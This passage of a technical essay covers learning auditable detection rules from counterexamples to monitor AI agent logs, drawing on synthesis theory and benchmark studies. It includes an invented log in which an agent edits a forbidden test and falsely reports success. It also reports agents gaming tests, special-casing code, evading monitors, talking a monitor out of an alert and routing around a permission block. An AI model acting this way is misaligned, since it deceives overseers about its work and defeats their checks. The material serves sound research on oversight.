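# Learning readable rules from counterexamples to monitor AI agent action logs

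## Agent action logs, rule-based monitors and the test-and-repair loop

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools to do things like open files, run commands and query databases, then uses the results to choose its next step. The software around the model records each run in an agent action log, which lists the instructions, tool calls with their arguments, results and messages in chronological order. A monitor reads these logs and raises an alert when a run looks wrong.

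AI agents produce more action logs than people can read. *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gathered 562,877 non-empty log archives from 90 days of GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system that starts coding agents on a schedule or when something happens in a code repository. One response is to have a language model write the monitor as short detection rules in code. A program runs the rules on logs that people have already labelled, and the model repairs any rule that misclassifies a log. The finished rules then run as ordinary code, without a language model. This approach descends from counterexample-guided synthesis, which builds programs by proposing a candidate, searching for a case that breaks it, and using that case to propose the next one.

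### Structured fields and free text

An ordinary system log comes from print statements that programmers wrote. A server may print "connection from 10.0.0.5 closed" a million times, changing only the address, so most of its lines fit a small number of templates.

Agent logs are only partly that regular. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes them as semi-structured. The logging framework fixes the type of each event, the identifier of the model and the link from an event to its parent. The rest is free text: users' questions, retrieved documents and model messages. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) offers a format in which every event has a unique identifier, a timestamp, two more identifiers that tie it to its run and its operation, and a body. The body may hold a method call and its duration, prompts and any reasoning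 the model exposes, or traffic with databases, web services and files.

Tool calls are only partly structured. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (2026) defines a tool call as a tool name plus an argument object, which software can log, replay and match to a particular version of the tool. But the arguments can hold anything. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for recording software activity, gives the field for tool-call arguments the type "any". When the tool is a command shell, the argument is a small program, and the same change to a file can appear in the log as a call to an editing tool, a one-line `sed` command or a Python script.

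The order of actions can also be complicated because a run can branch through subagents into a tree of sessions, as *TrajectoryDB* (2026) points out. In one code-review run in *GH-AWTrace*, the main agent dispatched three reviewers in parallel. One never responded, and the main agent went ahead because the other two agreed. Runs are also long. A single coding task may involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026). Detectors therefore usually judge a log window, a fixed-length stretch of consecutive entries, as one unit. A window can mix the work of several agents or separate an action from the instruction that would explain it.

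Some information never reaches the log. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for recording calls to language models, makes message content opt-in because it is likely to include personal data. A deployment that keeps the defaults may record which model ran and how many tokens it produced, but not the text of the messages. *AgentTrace* stores a summary of each method's arguments, which may omit the line that an agent changed. Fewer logging systems record reasoning and permissions than record inputs and outputs. The excerpts that Khelifi and colleagues print lack the full prompt, and a monitor cannot determine what an instruction ruled out without access to that instruction.

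### A coding agent that changes the test

The log below is invented, but its pattern is well documented. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) set coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by cheating. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was explicitly told not to modify the tests, but it changed an assertion that two objects differ into an assertion that they are the same. In the invented run, the test is correct, but a bug in the source code makes `parse_price("12.50")` return 12 instead of 12.5.

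| Entry | Time | Kind | Structured fields | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:00 | instruction | | "parse_price in src/prices.py drops the cents. Fix it. Do not change the tests." |
| 2 | 10:02:05 | tool call | tool: run_command; command: pytest tests/test_prices.py | |
| 3 | 10:02:08 | result | exit_code: 1 | expected 12.5, got 12 |
| 4 | 10:02:19 | message | | "The test expects cents but the function returns whole units. I will align the two." |
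| 5 | 10:02:24 | tool call | tool: edit_file; path: tests/test_prices.py | replaces `== 12.5` with `== 12` |
| 6 | 10:02:27 | tool call | tool: run_command; command: pytest tests/test_prices.py | |
| 7 | 10:02:30 | result | exit_code: 0 | 1 passed |
| 8 | 10:02:36 | message | | "Fixed. All tests pass." |

All tests do pass, and the bug is still there. Anyone who checked only the final test result would count the run as a success. A rule that reads the steps in between can flag it:

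```python
def test_changed_after_failure(window):
    fails = [e["entry"] for e in window if e.get("exit_code", 0) != 0]
    edits = [e["entry"] for e in window
             if e.get("tool") == "edit_file" and e["path"].startswith("tests/")]
    return any(f < t for f in fails for t in edits)
```

The rule finds the entries where a command failed and those where the agent edited a file under `tests/`. It returns true if any such edit comes after a failure, as entry 5 comes after entry 3. It does not use entries 4 and 8, so the agent's account of its own work cannot change the result.

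### Unusual actions and forbidden actions

"Anomaly" can mean behaviour that departs from what is normal or behaviour that departs from what someone has permitted. In the invented run it means the second, and behaviour can easily be one without being the other. Suppose the agent had tracked down the bug with `git bisect`, a command that finds the revision that introduced a bug by repeatedly halving the project's history. That command might not appear in any earlier log, but nothing in entry 1 forbids it.

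The edit in entry 5 is forbidden, but it would not stand out in some collections of logs. When Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated on one of the multi-file task sets in *ImpossibleBench*, they modified tests in more than 79% of cases. A detector that learned normal behaviour from those transcripts would treat test edits as routine. Unwanted behaviour is also common in ordinary use. *Wink* (2026) found some misbehaviour in around 29% of 42,920 real coding-agent runs, though its categories include tool failures as well as departures from instructions. On the coding tasks of *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59.33% of cases while still appearing to complete the task.

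Some actions are hard to label either way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task. One of its detectors flags any edit to the test files or deletion of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the test script in six runs, and its solution was correct every time. The researchers suspect that training had taught it to tidy up its own test files, and they class the deletions as a lesser misbehaviour. In a harder case from *GH-AWTrace*, a permission rule blocked an agent's shell command, and the agent wrote "Let me use a different approach" and published its summary by another route. Whether this was sensible recovery or circumvention depends on why the block existed, but the logged denial gives only the name of the rule.

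The input a monitor needs therefore depends on which meaning is chosen. Past logs alone can establish what is unusual, but somebody has to supply a policy, an instruction or labelled examples to establish what is forbidden.

### Rules, trained classifiers and language models that read the log

Rules, whether written by a person or synthesised by a program, take very little compute to run and always return the same verdict on the same log. They miss misconduct and errors that leave no fixed pattern. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) equipped a coding agent with LivePlan, a monitor that matches sequences of actions against predefined rules, and found that 35 of the 152 tasks the agent failed never triggered it. Two experts who studied those 35 runs found repairs to the wrong piece of code, faulty logic and half-finished fixes. These are lapses of skill rather than broken instructions,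 so the 23% doesn't estimate how often rules miss forbidden acts, though it does show a limit of matching action patterns. A trained classifier turns the run into numbers, such as timings, repetitions and the order of actions, and learns from earlier runs which combinations go with trouble. It can pick up regularities that nobody would think to write down, but readers can't check its fitted weights clause by clause, as they can a rule. A language model that reads the log can deal with free text, and in *EvilGenie* such judges made few errors on problems with unambiguous answers. However, it is slower and more expensive, and the agent's explanations can mislead it. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 look for cheating; the two caught 86–89% of it on self-contained programming problems and 42–65% on tasks that span many files. In one miss, the agent had defended its code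 as "backward compatibility" and the monitor accepted the excuse. Those models date from 2025 and newer ones may well catch more, but an agent's words will have some influence on any monitor that takes them into account.

Monitors of different kinds can also be combined, with a rule that takes little compute selecting the few windows worth checking with a language model. The combined monitor misses anything in the windows the rule skips.

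### Error rates when anomalies are rare

Comparing monitors takes four counts on labelled windows. A true positive (TP) is an alert on an anomalous window and a false positive (FP) an alert on a normal one; a false negative (FN) is an anomalous window that raises no alert, and a true negative (TN) a normal window that raises none. The usual measures follow:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are right.
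- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of anomalous windows that raise an alert.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of normal windows that raise an alert.

If 100 of 1,000,000 windows are anomalous, a monitor with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate catches 80 of them. It also raises about 1,000 false alerts on the 999,900 normal windows. About 13 in 14 alerts are therefore false, which gives a precision of roughly 7% (80 / 1,080) and an F1 of about 0.14. Raising precision to 50% at the same recall would require a false-positive rate of 0.008%, or one false alert per 12,500 normal windows.

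A rate of one anomalous window in 10,000 is plausible. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe monitor evasion in around 2% of them and severe misrepresentation of success in another 2% or so. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then quietly disabled them. A rate of 2% of sessions is equivalent to one window in 10,000 if each session yields 200 windows and each bad session contains a single bad window. Under those assumptions, 5,000 sessions give 1,000,000 windows, of which 100 are anomalous. The thousand false alerts then come to one for every five sessions.

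Test collections rarely have that mix. For the monitoring experiment on multi-file tasks, Zhong and colleagues used 2,371 transcripts of cheating and 2,300 from the ordinary benchmark. On such a half-and-half set, the monitor in the calculation would reach 99.9% precision. Recall and the false-positive rate can carry over from a balanced test to a deployment if the windows are similar in both, but precision and F1 cannot, because they also depend on how rare anomalies are.

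### The test-and-repair loop in five steps

1. People label windows from past logs as normal or anomalous, and put some of them aside for the end.
2. A language model receives an anomalous window next to similar normal ones, an arrangement known as contrastive sampling, and writes a rule that separates them.
3. A program runs the rule on the labelled windows and collects every wrong verdict. Each of these is a counterexample.
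4. The model revises the rule, either widening it to cover a missed case or adding an exclusion, a clause that keeps the rule silent in a named circumstance. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until no counterexample remains or the budget runs out.
5. The surviving rules go into the monitor, together with the order in which they run and a default verdict for windows that match none of them. The windows from step 1 that the model never saw give the error rates.

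CodeAD, a system for computer system logs, works broadly this way. Labelling agent logs is difficult because a run's recorded outcome is a poor substitute for a human judgement. In *GH-AWTrace*, 31.7% of the archives come from failed runs, but some of those runs failed for reasons such as a model provider rejecting the agent's credentials. The invented run ended with exit code 0, which normally indicates success.

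The five-line rule might need repair after a second labelled run, in which a shop has stopped charging cents and the user asks the agent to "change the tests" accordingly. The agent runs the old tests, sees them fail and correctly edits them, but the rule still fires. This false alarm is a counterexample. If the log has a field for permissions, the model can add an exclusion for runs in which `tests/` is writable. Otherwise, the exclusion must rest on the wording of the instruction. A clause that silences the rule whenever the instruction contains "change the tests" would also silence it on the original log, where entry 1 reads "Do not change the tests". The next pass through step 3 would run the rule on that log again and return the missed violation to the model as a new counterexample.

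The loop finds other faults in the rule only if the labelled windows include cases that expose them. An agent can make the edit recorded in entry 5 with `sed` through the `run_command` tool, and the rule misses it because it looks for `edit_file`. The agent can also leave `tests/` alone and change how the tests run. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists changes to `pytest.ini`, dependency versions, timeouts, retries and the selection of tests among the shortcuts open to coding agents. If the labelled windows include no such case, the loop finds no counterexample and stops with a perfect score. Classic counterexample-guided synthesis avoids this by using a complete checker, which finds a counterexample whenever one exists in the domain it covers. A finite set of labelled windows can't guarantee that.

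### What makes a rule auditable

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, observe that even a correct final answer does not reveal which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls behind it had any justification. A monitor's alert has the same defect if it arrives without grounds. A rule is auditable when an outsider can do four things with it:

- read it, and predict from its text which windows it will flag;
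- rerun it on the same log and get the same verdict;
- trace each clause to the labelled cases or the policy that prompted it;
- state what it does not cover.

The rule for changed tests meets the first of the four criteria. Rerunning it requires the log as well as the code, and GitHub deletes the execution logs of public workflows after at most 90 days. To make the rule traceable, the loop has to store each counterexample with the clause it produced. Otherwise, the clause about writable directories looks arbitrary to anyone who can't look up the shop that stopped charging cents. Coverage is the hardest of the four to check because the rule's five lines don't mention `sed` or `pytest.ini`, so an auditor has to know about them from elsewhere. None of these criteria covers whether the log itself is complete and unaltered.

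This raises the questions of whether people can check such rules once a monitor holds dozens of them, with exclusions added over many repairs, and whether the rules can keep up with agents whose behaviour is open-ended. No published study appears to test executable rules, a repair loop and agent logs together, so we have to answer these questions using work on the separate parts.

*ImpossibleBench* gives a reason to take the second question seriously. On the task set where Claude models mostly edited the tests, GPT-5 and o3 used each of four cheating methods more than 14% of the time. Besides editing tests, they wrote objects that compare as equal to anything, functions that count their calls and change their answer, and code that recognises a particular test and returns the expected result. Claude models sometimes used these other methods too, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 once added a call counter,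 but a loop that learned only from the Claude runs would have had far fewer counterexamples for these three methods than for test edits.

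## What learning from counterexamples can guarantee

A test-and-repair loop can stop with a wrong rule because it has run out of labelled cases. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis prevents this, but only under assumptions that a monitor for agent logs rarely meets. The learner must never return to a refuted rule, the checker must be complete, and the correct verdicts must be specified exactly.

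### The algorithm and why it stops

Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, presented the algorithm in 2006 as a way to finish incomplete programs. The programmer writes a slow version of a function that is easy to check, and a sketch of a fast version with holes in place of the parts that are hard to work out. One of their sketches is meant to pick out the rightmost 0 in a binary word. It reads `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, and the synthesiser fills the holes with 0 and 1. In general, the synthesiser looks for values c of the holes that make the sketch S agree with the slow program P on every input x:

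∃c ∀x: P(x) = S(x, c)

Two solvers take turns. The first looks for values that work on a short list of inputs, which starts with one random input. The second looks for any input on which those values fail. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and the first solver tries again. If no such input exists, the program is complete.

The same procedure applies to rules. Let H be the class of candidate rules, and let φ(R, x) be true when rule R gives the right verdict on input x. The task is to find a rule R in H such that φ(R, x) holds for every x.

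1. Propose a rule R from H that is right on every stored counterexample.
2. Have the checker search for an input x on which φ(R, x) is false.
3. If no such input exists, return R. Otherwise store x and go back to step 1.

Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, point out that such a loop must end when H is finite and every round brings an example that rules out at least one candidate. A counterexample x rules out the rule R that produced it, because R is wrong on x and step 1 never proposes a rule that is wrong on a stored case. Each failed round therefore permanently removes at least one candidate. A correct rule is right on every input, so no counterexample can remove it. If H contains a correct rule, at most |H| − 1 rounds can fail before only correct rules remain, and the loop ends within |H| rounds. If H contains none, the candidates run out after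 at most |H| failures, and the loop can report that no rule in H is correct. These guarantees depend on a complete checker, because if the checker misses a counterexample in step 2, step 3 can return a wrong rule.

Solar-Lezama and colleagues count inputs instead of candidates. An input of m bits has 2^m possible values, and each value can be a counterexample only once.

The loop usually needs far fewer rounds than either bound. For an implementation of the AES cipher, Solar-Lezama and colleagues left 32,768 bits of lookup tables for the synthesiser to fill. That allows 2^32,768 different programs, and the loop found a correct one after 655 rounds, in a little over an hour. So few rounds can be enough because one counterexample usually removes many candidates at once. Suppose a rule for agent logs checks ten yes-or-no facts about a window and requires, forbids or ignores each of them. There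 are 3^10 = 59,049 such rules. Exactly 2^10 = 1,024 of them fire on any given window, since for each fact the rule must either match the window or ignore the fact. At the start of the search, a missed violation therefore removes the 58,025 rules that don't fire on it, while a false alarm removes only the 1,024 that do.

Some classes of rules are harder to narrow down. Jha and Seshia relate the number of rounds to the teaching dimension of a class, which is the number of labelled examples a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest target in it. In the worst case, any loop of this kind needs at least that many examples, and for some classes the number is |H| − 1. One such class contains, for each command, a rule that flags only that command, plus one rule that flags nothing. To establish that nothing is forbidden, the teacher has to label every command as allowed.

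### Three rounds on the test-editing rule

Take the rule about edited tests, and suppose that the logging software supplies three yes-or-no facts about each window:

- E: the agent edited a file under `tests/`.
- P: the run's permissions allow changes to `tests/`.
- F: a release freeze is in force, which suspends that permission.

Suppose also that the team has a complete policy, under which an edit to the tests is a violation unless the run has permission and there is no freeze. Three facts allow only eight kinds of window, so a complete checker can try them all:

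```python
from itertools import product

def check(rule):
    for E, P, F in product([True, False], repeat=3):
        violation = E and (not P or F)
        if rule(E, P, F) != violation:
            return E, P, F          # a counterexample
    return None                     # the rule is right on all eight
```

A rule assigns one of two verdicts to each of the eight kinds of window, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules that behave differently. The loop might run as follows.

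| Round | Proposed rule | Counterexample | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fire if E | permitted edit, no freeze: false alarm | 128 |
| 2 | fire if E and not P | permitted edit during a freeze: missed violation | 64 |
| 3 | fire if E and (not P or F) | none | |

The first rule is too broad. The second adds an exception for runs with permission, but the exception lets through an edit made during a freeze. The third is correct, which we know because the checker went through all eight kinds of window and found no error. The two counterexamples alone would not have been enough, because 64 different rules agree with both of them. If the loop had used a set of labelled runs instead of `check`, and none of those runs came from a freeze, it would have stopped after round 2 with a perfect score.

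The guarantee also doesn't cover the code that computes the three facts. If the code that computes E looks only for calls to `edit_file`, the rule from round 3 misses `sed` edits as the original rule did, even though the checker has approved the new rule.

### A language model as the learner

The solver of Solar-Lezama and colleagues can't propose a candidate that fails a stored case, but a language model given those cases in its prompt may still write a rule that fails one. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) point out in *AUTOCEDAR* that the model keeps no record of which candidates remain possible, so a failure from an earlier round can come back in the next attempt. The set of remaining candidates can then grow as well as shrink, and the limit of |H| rounds no longer applies.

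Checking each new rule against all the stored counterexamples, and rejecting it if it gets any wrong, partly fixes the problem, because the loop then can't return a rule that repeats an old mistake. But the model can still keep proposing the same rejected rule, so designers have to limit the number of attempts. AutoCedar, built by Vatsa and colleagues, stops after 20 attempts by default and returns nothing. It also compares each candidate with earlier ones and tells the model when the search is repeating itself.

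The size of H is also a problem. Rules written in an ordinary programming language form an infinite class, and Jha and Seshia note that the loop may never end for such a class. Capping the length of the rules makes the class finite, but still too large for the bound to be useful. Even with an alphabet of only three letters, there are about 4 × 10^28 strings of 60 letters.

What a learner can learn also depends on its memory. A learner that can store every counterexample can learn just as much when the checker returns arbitrary ones, because it can always query the checker again for a more convenient case. Jha and Seshia prove that this fails for a learner with bounded memory, which can learn some classes only if the checker returns only counterexamples smaller than a correct example already seen. A model whose prompt holds only the latest few log windows is in a similar position, so the windows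 it gets may determine whether it ever finds the rule.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a language model does in this role when the checker and the specification are both perfect. The model had to recover a hidden regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings, from strings labelled as matching or not. Software can decide exactly whether two regular expressions describe the same set, and the checker had access to the hidden expression. For each proposal, the checker built a small state machine that accepts precisely the strings on which the two expressions disagree, and returned samples of those strings.

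The main experiments used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and compared three settings. In the first, the model received up to 3,000 randomly chosen labelled strings and no counterexamples. In the second, it received counterexamples for up to 12 rounds. The third added a reflection step, in which the model explained what was wrong with its last attempt, and a repair step, which sent back any expression that was invalid or got a stored case wrong. A run counted as a success only if the final expression was exactly equivalent to the hidden one. Difficulty depended mostly on how deeply the hidden expression nested its repetition operators.

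| Expressions | Random examples | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple syntax, nesting 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Simple syntax, nesting 4 (hardest) | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |
| Extended syntax, nesting 1 | 66.7% | 77.8% | 84.1% |
| Extended syntax, nesting 2 (hardest) | 38.9% | 68.5% | 74.1% |

Counterexamples account for most of the gain in the hardest groups. Yet on the hardest simple expressions, 39 of the 63 runs failed even with the full method, although the checker never missed an error. A classical learner with enough rounds would certainly have succeeded. The failures come from the learner, and a better learner has fewer of them. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved 85.7% of the same group.

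Liu and colleagues ran several smaller tests that help show how to build such a loop. One test removed the repair step, which gives the model three tries and then passes on its best-scoring candidate, though that candidate may still contradict an old counterexample. Without this step, success fell from 100.0% to 85.7% at nesting depth one, from 85.7% to 66.7% at depth two, and from 76.2% to 66.7% at depth three. Each figure comes from 21 runs, so the differences are only two to four runs, but success fell at all three depths. In another test, asking for ten candidates per round and keeping the best did no better than asking for one.

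The form of the counterexamples made a larger difference. The checker could merge many of them into one pattern, so that `S[0-9]#run` stands for `S2#run`, `S8#run` and eight others that the proposal gets wrong in the same way. With merged counterexamples, success at a nesting depth of two rose from 47.6% to 85.7%. This would be hard to copy when learning log rules. Merging ten windows into a pattern is safe only if every window that fits the pattern deserves the same verdict, and a handful of labels doesn't establish that. More generally, Liu and colleagues could compare each proposal with the right answer, which people who monitor agents don't have.

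### Test suites as checkers

Jha and Seshia distinguish correctness queries, which a complete checker can answer, from counterexample queries, which are all that a finite set of labelled windows can answer. The windows may contain no counterexample even when the candidate rule is wrong. This limit applies to every test-and-repair loop, including the repair step of CodeAD.

Even formal checkers often work within limits. The checker in *Program Sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) is a bounded model checker, which explores a program's behaviour up to a fixed size or depth. The earlier system completed a sketch of a fast multiplication algorithm and verified it for inputs of size 12. The result works for all sizes, but the system's designers left the programmer to prove that.

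Jha and Seshia show that limiting the size of counterexamples can prevent the loop from identifying the correct rule, however many rounds it runs. Suppose each candidate rule accepts all numbers above some threshold, and every threshold in the class is above 1,000. Any two candidates then disagree only on numbers above 1,000, so a checker that tests only numbers up to 1,000 can't distinguish them. Similarly, if the log window is fixed at 100 entries, the loop can't learn a rule that connects an edit with an instruction 500 entries earlier.

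Automated program repair is a practical example of using a test suite in place of a complete checker. A repair tool changes a faulty program until it passes its tests, much as the test-and-repair loop changes a rule until it is right on the labelled windows. Researchers call a patch that passes every test but is still wrong an overfitting patch, a term that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) credits to Smith and colleagues. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) reports that Qi and colleagues found overfitting rates of 92% to 98% for three repair techniques in 2015, and that Le and colleagues found rates of 73% to 81% on two collections of C programs in 2018.

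Part of the problem was how the tests were run. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an audit of 33 studies, reports that in one setup for repairing the PHP interpreter, the patched interpreter was itself used in judging its tests. Long and Rinard also analysed the search spaces of two repair tools and found that wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Enlarging the search space could make the results worse, because a tool that stops at an early passing patch then had more wrong ones to stop at. The same could happen with detection rules, because a richer rule language can express more of the correct rules but also many more wrong ones that fit the labels.

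Language models also overfit, though less than those early tools. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) studied 449 real issues from Python projects. One system wrote a patch for each issue, and another wrote a test from the issue's description. The researchers then ran hidden tests from the project's own fix. Of the patches that passed the generated test, 21.8% failed the hidden tests with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 33.0% with GPT-4o.

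They then added a loop, similar to the one for detection rules, in which the model could revise the code or the test up to 15 times until the test passed. The overfitting rates rose to 25.5% and 35.9%. With Claude, the loop produced 22 newly passing patches, of which 14 failed the hidden tests. The other 8 were correct, but one was for an issue that already had a correct patch, and the loop broke correct patches for two other issues, so the net gain was 5.

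One failure concerns Django, a web framework whose administration page displayed JSON data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked only one valid value. The revised patch passed it by converting values with a standard JSON function and displaying an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. The hidden test included a value that was not valid JSON and required the page to display it.

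Ahmed and colleagues also tried to prevent overfitting by hiding the test and other diagnostic information from the model and revealing only that the test had not yet passed. Claude then produced 14 newly passing patches, but 8 of them still failed the hidden tests. In another experiment, they gave the models the hidden tests for the issue. Of the patches that passed these tests, 5.8% of Claude's and 11.3% of GPT-4o's broke something that had worked before. Similarly, repairing a rule to catch a missed case can make it fail on cases it used to get right, which is a reason to rerun it on every labelled window after each repair and not just on the latest counterexample.

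Both models are now old, but the problem is not limited to them. *SWE-bench Verified* is a benchmark of 500 such issues on which developers of coding agents compete. Wu and colleagues report that when the SWE-ABS project strengthened the benchmark's tests, the new tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) warns that overfitting may inflate the success rates on the benchmark's leaderboards, and notes that work aimed at the AI community tends to report only whether the tests pass. Stricter tests can also reject correct patches that solve an issue differently from the reference patch. Before the main evaluation, the SWE-ABS team found that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of its new tests required incidental features of the reference patch.

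None of these percentages transfers to detection rules. A rule is much shorter than most patches, so it has less room for special cases, and a labelled set can hold thousands of windows, whereas an issue has a few tests. But the reason for the overfitting still applies. As Wu and colleagues put it, a test that influenced the choice of patch can't afterwards count as unseen validation, and the same is true of the windows used to repair a rule.

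### What fresh cases can establish

Cases that were not used to write or repair a rule can still put an upper limit on its error rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent cases produce no error is (1 − p)^n. When p = 3/n, this chance is about e^−3, or 5%. A rule that makes no errors on n fresh cases therefore has an error rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 cases.

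Measuring missed violations and measuring false alarms require separate samples. A monitor has to catch all of 300 fresh anomalous windows to show that it misses fewer than 1% of such windows. If one window in 10,000 is anomalous, people would have to search about 3 million randomly chosen windows to find 300. In the earlier calculation, half of all alerts were right only if the false-positive rate was as low as 0.008%. Showing that the rate is that low takes 37,500 fresh normal windows with no alerts.

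The cases must also be independent. Three hundred windows from three runs are closer to three cases than to 300, because a rule that is wrong about one window is often wrong about neighbouring windows in the same run. The bound applies to the average over the mix of cases the sample represents, so it gives no assurance about failure types that were never sampled.

Reusing the same cases after a repair invalidates the bound. Suppose 20 rules each have a true error rate of 1% and make their errors independently. Each rule has a 5% chance of passing 300 cases without an error, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 63%. Trying them in turn and keeping the first that passes will therefore probably produce a clean result that is very weak evidence of a low error rate. A repair loop makes this worse if it also shows the failed cases to the model, because the model can then write those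 cases into the rule. For example, a rule that lists all 300 windows with their labels makes no errors on them, whatever its error rate on other windows.

The same cases can test a limited number of rules if the model learns only that a rule failed, not on which cases, and the process stops at the first rule that passes. Under these conditions, the sequence of attempts could have been fixed in advance. For up to 20 attempts, it is enough to allow each rule a 5%/20 chance of passing when its error rate is above the limit, which raises the limit from about 3/n to about 6/n. A limit of 1% then takes 600 cases. Once anyone looks at the errors in order to fix them, those cases become training material and the next claim needs new ones.

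The bound also stops holding when the data shifts, even if the rule stays the same. Wu and colleagues describe a reassessment by Yang and colleagues of nine methods for telling correct patches from overfitting ones. On 1,988 patches from a repair tool that produced a different mix of changes, methods based on similarity and on trained classifiers did worse than before. A monitor faces such a shift whenever the agent gets a new model, tool or kind of task, so zero errors on 300 windows recorded before the change do not bound the error rate after it.

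### Correct by the specification, wrong by the intent

Even a complete checker needs a specification φ to check against, and for "anomalous", in either sense, people's labels usually have to stand in for φ. Jha and Seshia assume that the labels are correct, and the termination argument depends on that assumption. A correct rule disagrees with a wrong label, so if elimination is permanent, a single mislabelled window removes every correct rule from H.

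Judging whether an agent overstepped an instruction is probably no easier than judging whether a patch does what an issue asked for, and people often disagree or can't decide about patches. According to Wu and colleagues, Le and colleagues had 35 professional developers judge 189 patches, with five judgements for each. All five agreed on 118 patches. In PatchDiff, a study of patches from three coding systems, researchers inspected 77 patches that behaved differently from the reference solution. They judged 22 wrong and 4 right, and could not decide about the other 51.

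Access control is a more favourable case because much of φ can be formalised. AutoCedar's policies are written in Cedar, a language whose `permit` and `forbid` rules specify who may do what to which resource. Cedar's developers supply a tool that translates two policies into logical formulas, then either proves that the first allows nothing the second denies or returns a request that the first allows and the second denies. The tool is a complete checker for the fragment of Cedar it supports, because it covers every possible request.

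Before AutoCedar writes a policy, it turns the written requirements into floors and ceilings, which a reviewer approves in small units. A floor is a set of requests that the policy must allow. A ceiling is the set outside which it must allow nothing. For each kind of request, the policy has to lie between the two:

floor ⊆ requests that the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

If the requirements don't settle a case, it falls between the floor and the ceiling, and the policy may decide it either way. A language model then writes the policy, and the checker tests it against every floor and ceiling, which stay fixed throughout.

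When a check fails, the model receives a repair message with a direction. TIGHTEN means the policy allows something above a ceiling, and LOOSEN means it denies something in a floor. EXPAND applies to tasks that also require the policy to allow at least one request from some set, and it means the policy currently allows none. In the running example of Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album online. Band members and the producer may download tracks, but nobody may download a track under embargo. The researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand. The checker returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track, and the repair message included that request, the ceiling that had failed and the direction TIGHTEN.

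Vatsa and colleagues tested which parts of this matter by giving GPT-5.5, set to low reasoning, 100 tasks with ready-made schemas and checks.

| What the model received | Tasks solved | Violations left per task |
|---|---|---|
| Description and schema, one attempt | 85 | 15.58 |
| The same with the list of checks, one attempt | 84 | 0.27 |
| Repeated attempts with the checker's raw output | 94 | 0.10 |
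| Repeated attempts with directed repair messages | 100 | 0.00 |

Seeing the checks in advance brought the failed policies much closer to the target but solved no more tasks. Repeated attempts against the checker solved ten more, and adding directed messages solved another six. Six tasks out of 100 is a modest gain, but the messages added almost no overhead. A loop that learns detection rules can easily use such messages too, because a false alarm always means the rule is too broad and a missed case always means it is too narrow.

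A second test measured how often policies that pass their checks are also correct. It used 200 written requirements, each with a reference policy that AutoCedar never received. This time AutoCedar had to work out the floors and ceilings from the text. It completed 197 policies, all of which passed every check. Of those, 178 allowed exactly the same requests as the reference. The same model without AutoCedar matched the reference in 132 of the 200 cases.

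All 19 mismatches came from errors in the floors and ceilings. In 16 cases a floor included requests that the reference denies, in two a ceiling excluded requests that the reference allows, and in one both errors occurred. The checker worked correctly each time, but it certified a policy for the wrong target. The mismatch rate of about one in ten may be higher for ordinary requirements, because a language model wrote the 200 texts from structured specifications. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that this made the texts more explicit than real documents. The instructions that people type to coding agents are usually even vaguer than those documents.

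Part of this method looks feasible for agent logs. A team could write a floor for alerts, the windows that must raise one, and a ceiling, the only windows that may. If a rule looks only at tool names and file paths, and the policy states its limits as path patterns, a program could compare the two exactly. Simple path patterns are regular expressions of the kind that Liu and colleagues' checker handles. If the policy mentions the freeze, the program would find it even though nobody included it in the labelled runs. No such checker exists for a rule that depends on whether "tidy up the tests" gives permission to delete a test, and the only evidence for that rule is a set of cases that somebody has judged.

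## Experiments on computer system logs

Public logs from supercomputers and server clusters have labels for hundreds of thousands of windows, far more than anyone has for agent runs, so they are good for testing the loop. *CodeAD* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published design to the monitor discussed so far. In these experiments, an "anomaly" is a departure from normal behaviour, in practice a fault such as a failed component or a refused connection. None of the datasets labels forbidden actions.

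### How CodeAD writes and tests a rule

CodeAD cuts a log into windows of 20 lines and has a language model write two kinds of Python function. A normal rule returns true on windows it recognises as normal, and an abnormal rule returns true on windows it recognises as anomalous. CodeAD builds the normal rules first:

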